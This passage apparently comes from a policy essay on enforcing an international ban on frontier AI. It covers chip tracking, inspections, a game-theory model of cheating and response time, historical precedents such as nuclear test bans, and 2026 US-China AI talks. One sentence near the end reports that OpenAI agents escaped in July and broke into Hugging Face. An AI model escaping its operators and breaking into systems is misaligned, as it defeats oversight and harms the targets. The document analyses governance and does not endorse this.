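| Re-running samples of past work | False reports of what chips computed | 1–5 years | Code and models, unless both sides trust the place where it happens |
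| Tamper-proof monitors beside chips | Forbidden computation | 2–5 years | Very little, if their security holds |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and hidden chips | Under a year | Whatever the person knows |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Inspectors can watch a small number of factories, but a stolen AI chip looks much like any other computer part. To find chips already sold, governments would compare manufacturers' sales records with what owners declare. Scher and colleagues expect this to help even against secret state projects, which probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

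Electricity use also reveals large sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. That takes large transmission lines, which show up in satellite images. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would probably show up too. Scher and colleagues also propose inspecting aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, in case one has been converted into a data centre.

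Satellite images rarely show whether a data centre runs AI, so somebody still has to go inside. They also help little with sites that have fewer than about 1,000 H100s. For those sites, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on sales records, inspections, informants and monitoring of the black market.

At a declared site, inspectors would count the chips, check their serial numbers and watch the exits. These checks would reveal fairly little about anyone's AI, but armies and intelligence agencies also own data centres and may not want foreigners in them at all. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. That would make it easier for governments to sign, but would weaken the checks in the places where a government could most easily keep a secret.

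Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, so the method would fail if someone could extract the key and use it elsewhere. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure hardware of this kind, and thought good versions were two to five years away.

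### Checking what the chips compute

Training a model and running one use the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors can't easily tell them apart. Inspectors could read the code, which needs no new technology, but the code and the models might be among a government's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart compare these secrets to the location of nuclear weapons. Most of the other methods are meant to show whether a computation is allowed without revealing much else about it.

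The most practical way for now to prevent data centres from training large models, while still letting them run existing ones, is to slow down the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a large model, they constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Answering users' questions takes far less communication. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. This suits an agreement that leaves existing models in use, and it works with existing equipment. However, it might interfere with permitted services that handle video, and it would stop working if researchers got much better at training over slow connections.

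Inspectors could also check the operator's records of what its chips did, repeating small parts of the work to see if they get the same results. If the confirmed work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a large secret training run. The inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

Tamper-proof monitors might eventually remove much of this difficulty. Engineers would seal a second processor in a box with the AI chip to monitor or limit the chip's work. Any attempt to open the box would destroy the chip. Governments might then not need to know where the chip was, but each would have to believe that the other had not built a secret way around the monitor.

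An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on physical access and slow links. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check. Better verification technology would let more chips stay on with fewer foreign inspectors on site, so governments have a reason to fund it before they agree on anything else.

Secret projects also need researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancel any contract that required their silence. Interviews and whistleblowing can reveal almost any kind of violation without new technology. They would probably work less well in a country that watches its citizens closely and can stop them leaving.

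### Why research is harder to monitor

The MIRI draft also forbids research into better ways of training AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help enforce that ban, from whistleblower rewards to lie detectors. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable.

Researchers usually need chips to test their ideas, but often not many. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that around half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so researchers could have developed those innovations without an inspector seeing their hardware.

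Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers who want to reach the frontier generally need them, because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale. A secret group could make a discovery on a few hidden chips, but it could not use the new method in a large monitored data centre without risking detection, because inspectors would check the code.

Few people can advance the frontier, which also helps. Governments could interview them and put auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. Software could scan those organisations' code and show inspectors only the suspicious parts. Most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

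Even the pessimistic end of that range would make a big difference. Suppose better methods now make training ten times more efficient each year, and progress falls in proportion to effort. With a tenth of the effort, the yearly gain would be about 1.26-fold, and a fixed limit on training would weaken a hundredfold in 20 years instead of two. The remaining researchers might be unusually determined or well funded, though, so progress could fall less than effort does.

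This calculation also assumes that people do the research. Once AI can do it, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. It no longer has to recruit rare experts, whom a government might be watching and who might become whistleblowers. Scher thinks automated research makes secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. Amodei says AI is already increasingly able to build its successors, so governments may face this difficulty from the first day of an agreement.

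Automation helps inspectors in one way, because governments can watch AI much more closely than they could decently watch people. Software could check everything users ask a model and everything it writes, much as companies already check for attempts to make weapons. But this works only on monitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips. Governments could instead allow chips to run only approved models, but nobody can yet show reliably that a model is unable to do AI research.

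Governments could also misuse these powers, as Scher warns. The danger is greatest with monitoring individual researchers, which is also the power that automation would make less useful.

### How long a country would have to respond

Detecting a secret project helps only if there is still time to act. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time detection would leave and when that would be enough to hold an agreement together.

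In the main example, a leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. When it is not pausing, it advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the gap between them shrinks each month by a + s × (the remaining gap), where a is the speed of the follower's own research and s is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after

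T = (1/s) × ln(1 + sG/a)

months, where G is the gap at the start. Borrowing slows down as there is less left to borrow. Gan's follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas at first, so although it is only six months behind, it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader has those 12 months to notice and respond.

That time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but that research capacity doubles only once a year because returns diminish. A secret project that starts 12 months into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity and catches up in 8.6 months. One that starts after 24 months catches up in 5.7. The leader then has less than half as much time to respond as it had at the start of the pause, even if both countries obeyed every rule until then and its AI is as far ahead as ever.

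Gan then asks whether the two governments would still choose to comply. Each gets a payoff that combines survival, control over the future and the cost of development:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

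Monitoring can deter cheating. Discoveries happen at random, at an average rate that depends on how much the countries spend on monitoring. If one country discovers the other's cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because continuing to wait would give it only 0.6. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if it is discovered in time and 3.2 if it is not. Staying honest is at least as good if the chance of discovery in time is about 32% or more.

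When the follower can catch up sooner, the countries must pay for more frequent discoveries to keep that chance at 32%. But neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring each country must pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
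| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of deterring cheating reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, both countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than accept the cost.

Gan finds two ways to make cooperation last longer. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, the chance of catastrophe under cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8%. That makes cooperation worth more, so it holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8, which is where the model stops applying. By then the pause has about four months left, so the leader would restart on schedule before a secret project could catch up.

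Other changes to the example bring the date forward, or prevent an agreement altogether:

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The two are equally capable, and a secret gain of 12 months' full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
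| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

These dates illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The model also counts a temporary lead as a victory. If the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the follower would take the lead for a while, but the original leader would still be first to build AI better than top human experts in every field. A government that cared only about finishing first would have much less reason to fear such a follower.

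The assumption about computing power is probably too pessimistic for some agreements. Gan assumes that countries quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's stock of AI computing power is on course to grow about 2.5-fold. The MIRI draft would also let its council limit chip production. If computing power stopped growing, it would no longer shorten the time to respond, though secret improvements in training methods still could.

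But Gan's standard for successful deterrence is low. With a 32% chance of discovery in time, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. That chance of discovery may be enough to deter a government that calculates exactly as the model does, but it is not enough for anyone who thinks a single success could kill everybody. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

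Detected cheating might also go unanswered. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but in Gan's simulation of the race, the chance is 80%. At 80%, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower would have no reason to fear discovery. Safety research during the pause eventually lowers the risk enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, but cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

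### Stopping a country that cheats

Scher and colleagues propose stopping the cheat instead. Under their draft, a suspected country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council orders an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

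Force is supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what would make it stop, and stop when the threat is gone. It may not occupy territory or try to change the target country's government. These rules also apply to attacks on countries outside the agreement. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains a possible target afterwards.

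The procedure works badly when the suspect is the United States or China. Either could use its veto on the council to block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Both can also veto action by the Security Council. The other country could still impose its own sanctions. But the draft lets any member use force on "credible evidence" without the council's permission, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. A dispute between the two most important members could therefore skip several of the peaceful steps.

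Gan's model leaves out false alarms, but credible evidence can be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it did not have. The MIRI draft would allow an attack on a country that intended to start forbidden work soon, and intent is even harder to establish from outside.

Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise while another bombs its data centres. Scher and colleagues point to the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer worm Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built them, and sanctions did not stop it.

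Scher and colleagues mention less violent options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could keep important data centres in third countries that would seize them if a member withdrew. These might deter cheating with much less risk of war, but the first two need hardware that a determined government could not bypass. They would also do nothing about chips that inspectors had never found.

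Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert means and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try. They argued that countries were already in roughly this situation because data centres are so easy to attack.

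This approach needs no treaty or foreign inspectors, and ordinary AI development can continue. But it gives governments no agreed line between ordinary development and a bid for dominance. Under the MIRI draft, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is plainly a violation. Without a treaty, each government would have to judge from its spies' reports when a rival's steady progress had become intolerable, and the rival would have no established way to prove that its progress had not reached that point. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that governments make their threats clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, which would reduce the risk of misunderstandings and civilian deaths.

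An inspection system lets frightened governments investigate before they attack, and lets an innocent country clear itself. Those are good reasons to prefer a treaty, even if its members would ultimately rely on the same threats of attack. The threats work best against huge data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to hit. They would work much less well against automated AI researchers running on a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

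## What earlier bans on technologies show

No government has enforced a ban on advanced AI, but governments have restricted other dangerous technologies. Hamilton and colleagues relied mainly on two examples, a United Nations declaration on human cloning and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but neither is a very good guide to a ban on AI.

### Cloning and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 2005 the UN approved a non-binding declaration against cloning, as UN News reported at the time in *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). It was not a treaty, so governments did not ratify it. The UN's record of the vote shows 84 countries in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining, with China, India, Japan, France and Britain all voting against. Several countries had already banned cloning years before. *Variations and voids*, a survey of national laws, lists bans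 in Peru (1997), Switzerland (1998) and Norway (2003). Hamilton and colleagues are therefore wrong about much of this history when they write that the UN "ratified" the declaration, that 70 countries then banned cloning, and that the only person known to have broken the rules is in prison in China.

The prisoner was presumably He Jiankui, who did not clone anyone but edited embryos to try to make the children more resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, after finding that he and his collaborators had forged ethics documents and misled doctors. He left prison in April 2022, more than a year before the paper was published, and opened a new laboratory in Beijing that November, according to Chun's *Responding to the Comeback of He Jiankui, ‘The CRISPR Baby Scientist’*. South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientist at centre of gene-editing baby scandal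 freed from jail* also reported his release. The declaration does call for bans on genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity, which arguably covers his work, but China had voted against it, and the court convicted him under Chinese rules.

The declaration grew out of a request by France and Germany in 2001 for a binding UN treaty against reproductive cloning, meaning the birth of a cloned child. Hardly any government wanted to defend reproductive cloning, but some also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which researchers take stem cells from a cloned embryo, while others wanted to pursue it. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the debate (United Nations, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*), and the effort ended with the declaration instead of a treaty. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and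 culture, took up the idea of a treaty again in 2008 but had made no practical progress by 2017, according to Langlois's *The global governance of human cloning*.

People who want to stop AI could repeat this mistake. A ban on superintelligence probably has much wider support than a ban on selling today's frontier models, so a coalition that insists on both might get neither.

There is still no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person. No global treaty forbids it, so people have probably held back mainly because the procedure is dangerous and few people want it, whereas many want more capable AI.

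The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has achieved more, but it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire any. An equivalent treaty for AI would let the United States and China keep developing it while everyone else stopped.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably helped, though alliances with a nuclear power also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. Of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. Its nuclear members also promised to work towards disarmament, but the nine countries still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according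 to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). In May 2026 the treaty's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran.

### Stopping nuclear tests

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a closer precedent, because the leading powers stopped tests they were using to improve their weapons. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere, and the public grew alarmed about radioactive fallout. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

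The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened ten weeks later, on 31 October. All three countries carried out last-minute tests in those ten weeks and then stopped, without a treaty or inspectors.

They held no full-scale tests for nearly three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The negotiators mostly argued about inspections, since a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. By early 1963 Kennedy would consider five or six inspections a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow two or three, but they could not close even that gap. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively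 weak position".

By then the moratorium had collapsed. In August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history. The University of Groningen's *Approaches toward world peace*, an outline of American history, infers from this speed that Soviet engineers had been preparing in secret for months while their diplomats negotiated.

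The halt had stopped tests, but not the design of new weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as all three countries had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the halt. People who study AI pauses call this kind of stored-up potential an overhang. A halt to AI training that let companies keep stockpiling chips could likewise be followed by a burst of training.

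The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to try again for a test ban. Negotiators finished a treaty in ten days once they set underground tests aside, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect without on-site inspections. France and China ignored it for years, and underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, as the National Security Archive (2013) documents. The treaty did end atmospheric testing by the superpowers, but not their arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it even helped the arms race by making underground tests routine.

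An AI agreement could end up with the same compromise. If governments kept the MIRI draft's limits on large training runs but dropped its research ban, which is much harder to check, AI might keep improving even if they all obeyed the agreement.

### A secret weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its 189 members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The ban has no time limit, and no inspectors enforce it. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them and had nuclear weapons.

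The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts this as a rare case of a member admitting that it broke the convention.

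Making a biological weapon takes much of the same equipment as making a vaccine, so it is hard to tell forbidden work from permitted work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with AI, which has the same problem. The parallel is weaker for the largest AI projects, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is much easier to find than a fermentation tank.

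The Soviet case also weakens the hope that insiders would expose a secret AI project. Biopreparat was a large programme, yet Western governments had no senior defector from it until Vladimir Pasechnik left in 1989, about 15 years after it began. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people, which would leave fewer insiders who could expose it.

### Two bans that worked

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put the experiment off. In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment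 until they understood the dangers better.

There is no good evidence that anyone broke this moratorium, although a laboratory could easily have done so in secret. It lasted about seven months, until about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. For example, researchers could use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into formal rules in 1976 and could withdraw grants from scientists who broke them. The dangers later proved much smaller than people had feared, and officials relaxed the rules.

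The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on AI looks similar, but no major laboratory paused. The 1974 letter came from scientists who were giving up a few months of their own research. Most of them depended on public grants, and nobody was yet selling products made with the technique, whereas AI companies already have customers and investors to satisfy. The biologists also had a fairly good idea of what containment would involve, but nobody knows how to contain a superintelligence.

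The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, but the first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, committed governments to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

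The Montreal Protocol at first required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, when governments could see that substitutes worked, they agreed to a full phase-out instead. Poorer countries got ten extra years and money to pay for the change. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so there was little to gain by refusing to join. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation for years but dropped its opposition in 1986, and it could expect to profit from selling the substitutes. Eventually every member of the UN joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

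Some producers still cheated on the CFC ban. Emissions of one CFC began to rise after 2012, and scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after they reported the rise in 2018. A delay of five or six years was short enough to protect the ozone layer, but it would be far too long for AI, where a secret project might overtake everyone else within a year.

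### How long a treaty takes

Hamilton and colleagues argued that a treaty would come too late, because AI that improved tenfold a year during five years of talks would become

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

times as capable. The multiplication is right, but both assumptions are questionable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the three mention, did take that long, at about 12 years. But the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, also on their list, took less than two years each.

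| Agreement | Time needed | Growth meanwhile at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | 10 weeks from Eisenhower's offer to the halt | 1.6-fold |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months of formal talks | 5.6-fold |
| Landmine ban | 14 months | 15-fold |
| Cluster munitions ban | 22 months | 68-fold |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 3 years from the first American draft | 1,000-fold |
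| The 2023 assumption | 5 years | 100,000-fold |

The landmine and cluster munitions bans were quick partly because their supporters did not wait for the United States, Russia and China, which still have not joined. An AI ban without the United States and China would be almost useless. The Montreal Protocol talks were quick and included the major powers, but they followed more than a decade of scientific and political argument about the ozone layer.

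The other assumption confuses the inputs to AI with the resulting performance. The three cite research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the size of its training run. Tenfold a year is a reasonable estimate for growth in inputs, and perhaps a low one. Multiplying Epoch AI's yearly growth rates for training costs (3.5-fold) and chip performance per dollar (1.5-fold) by a threefold gain from better methods gives about 16-fold a year.

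A model's capability does not grow in proportion to the computation used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly in line with C^(−0.05), where C is that computation. If C grows 100,000-fold, the error is multiplied by about 0.56, a fall of 44%. A modest fall in error can still produce a large gain in what a model can do, and the formula does not show how large.

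Results since 2023 are a better guide. In the 44 months between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2, tenfold growth a year would have multiplied the inputs by about 4,600. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 174. Zero on the index does not mean zero ability, so it makes no sense to call Fable 5.2 4,600 times, or even 1.4 times, as capable as GPT-4. But over that period AI went from making frequent mistakes in school mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The figure of 100,000 means very little, but the three were right that AI could change enormously during negotiations.

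Their argument also assumes that companies keep developing AI until everyone has signed. In 1958 and 1974, people stopped first and worked out the rules afterwards. The three partly recognized this when they suggested that a few governments could restrict the supply of chips to gain time for a treaty, though they guessed that even this might take several years to arrange.

The United States tried the opposite order with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The United States tested two more bombs within six weeks of making the proposal. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

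Finke proposes limiting AI training at once, while a new organisation spends up to five years drafting the conditions for relaxing the limits. This reverses the order of the ozone agreements, in which research came before binding limits, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned. If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the limits for another two years or let them end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

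The deadline would make the agreement easier to sign, since no government would be accepting a permanent ban. But a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to expire.

Stopping first also means stopping before a full inspection system exists, so an emergency halt would have to concentrate on large data centres, which governments can already find. It might last only until one government saw an advantage in restarting, as the 1958 halt to nuclear testing did after about three years, but three years would be a long time in AI development.

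### What AI shares with the bans that worked

| Ban | Who could do it | How visible it was | What people gave up | What replaced it | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments, then France | Atmospheric tests were obvious, small underground ones were not | Proof that new weapons worked | Design work, then underground tests after 1963 | For nearly three years |
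| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Any government with a vaccine industry | Barely visible | Weapons of doubtful military use | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Mostly, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Some recombinant DNA work, 1974–75 | A small number of skilled laboratories | Invisible until someone published | A few months of research | Safety rules that matched the risk | Yes |
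| CFCs, since 1989 | A few chemical companies at first | Measurable in the air | Cheap, convenient chemicals | Other chemicals | Yes, with some illegal production |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, but more as methods improve | Large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not | Possibly great medical, economic and military gains | Existing models and specialised AI | No one has tried |

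The main advantage of a ban on AI is that a few companies control the supply, as they did with CFCs. Regulators could watch the chemical factories and let people keep their old refrigerators. Governments could likewise track new chips and large training runs and leave existing models in use. But unlike old refrigerators, which cannot make more CFCs, today's models can help build better models. Barnett points out that if companies create a catastrophically dangerous model before a ban begins, governments will have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. Starting early would therefore make a ban much easier to enforce.

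AI most obviously lacks a good substitute. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it spreads. Armies gave up very little under that ban, because they could still use lasers to aim and measure distances, and had plenty of other ways to fight. Specialised AI might replace some of what a ban on general-purpose AI would forbid, particularly in medicine, but probably not all of it.

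*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) looks for precedents among technologies that made whole economies richer and finds very few. One is England's failed attempt to keep its industrial machinery to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machines. But England's rivals all wanted the machines, so this case is more like American limits on chip exports to China than a ban that both countries accept. A shared ban would remove the fear of falling behind a rival that obeyed it, though each country would still give up large profits.

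The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns. It slowed the construction of battleships for about 14 years, until Japan withdrew. Meanwhile, navies built powerful cruisers up to the size limit and developed aircraft carriers, which soon made battleships obsolete. AI companies would have similar reasons to look for whatever a limit on training still allowed.

The earlier bans could also survive some cheating. Illegal CFCs did limited damage to the ozone layer, and the Soviet Union's secret weapons did not win it the Cold War. If MIRI is right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban on AI would have to work better than any of these did. If the dangers are closer to those Narayanan and Kapoor expect, an imperfect ban might still do some good, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably has, but what people gave up for it would be harder to justify.

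## Whether governments would agree to one

A global ban on AI development in the next year or two looks very unlikely. Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026, and neither publicly offered to stop or slow AI development. By contrast, three countries had stopped nuclear tests within ten weeks of Dwight Eisenhower's offer to do so in 1958. A smaller agreement, on testing or on reporting incidents, is much more plausible because the US and Chinese governments have already started on one. They agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other about serious incidents.

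### What Trump and Xi agreed

American lawmakers and AI executives urged Trump to pursue a safety framework at the Washington summit on 24 September, but he ruled it out before the meeting began. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes his social media post, in which he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China did too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He presumably meant that the Department of Justice could prosecute people who misuse AI, though prosecutors would be much less useful against an AI that nobody controlled.

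Two days later he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears of AI to global warming, which he also calls a hoax, and said that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject.

The White House announced that the summit had led to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

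Nobody has explained which incidents the hotline would cover or what each side would tell the other. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had correctly predicted the hotline before the summit, thought its value would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it. It could still help a lot in an emergency. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick call could have corrected them.

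Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side of the talks. He favours modest, voluntary guardrails, while others in the administration disagree about whether to regulate AI at all. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

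Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA, the American state broadcaster, points out that no written statement mentioned this. In the vaguer Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts). Trump said he and Xi both saw some minimal safety measures as a good thing. When a reporter asked what these might be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

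That is a softer tone than in September, but his policy hardly changed. On the same day, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. VOA reports the word as "globalist", not "robust". If VOA's version is correct, he was objecting specifically to international rules, which a global ban would need.

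The two leaders are expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The other members may contribute little to any result on AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the Americans had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda.

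In the six stages that Scher and colleagues sketch, governments open secure channels and warn each other about major training runs before they negotiate any limits. The incident channel does part of this, so on a generous reading the two countries are near the start of a path that could lead to a ban. But a hotline is also useful to governments that intend to keep racing and want fewer accidents.

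### What China wants

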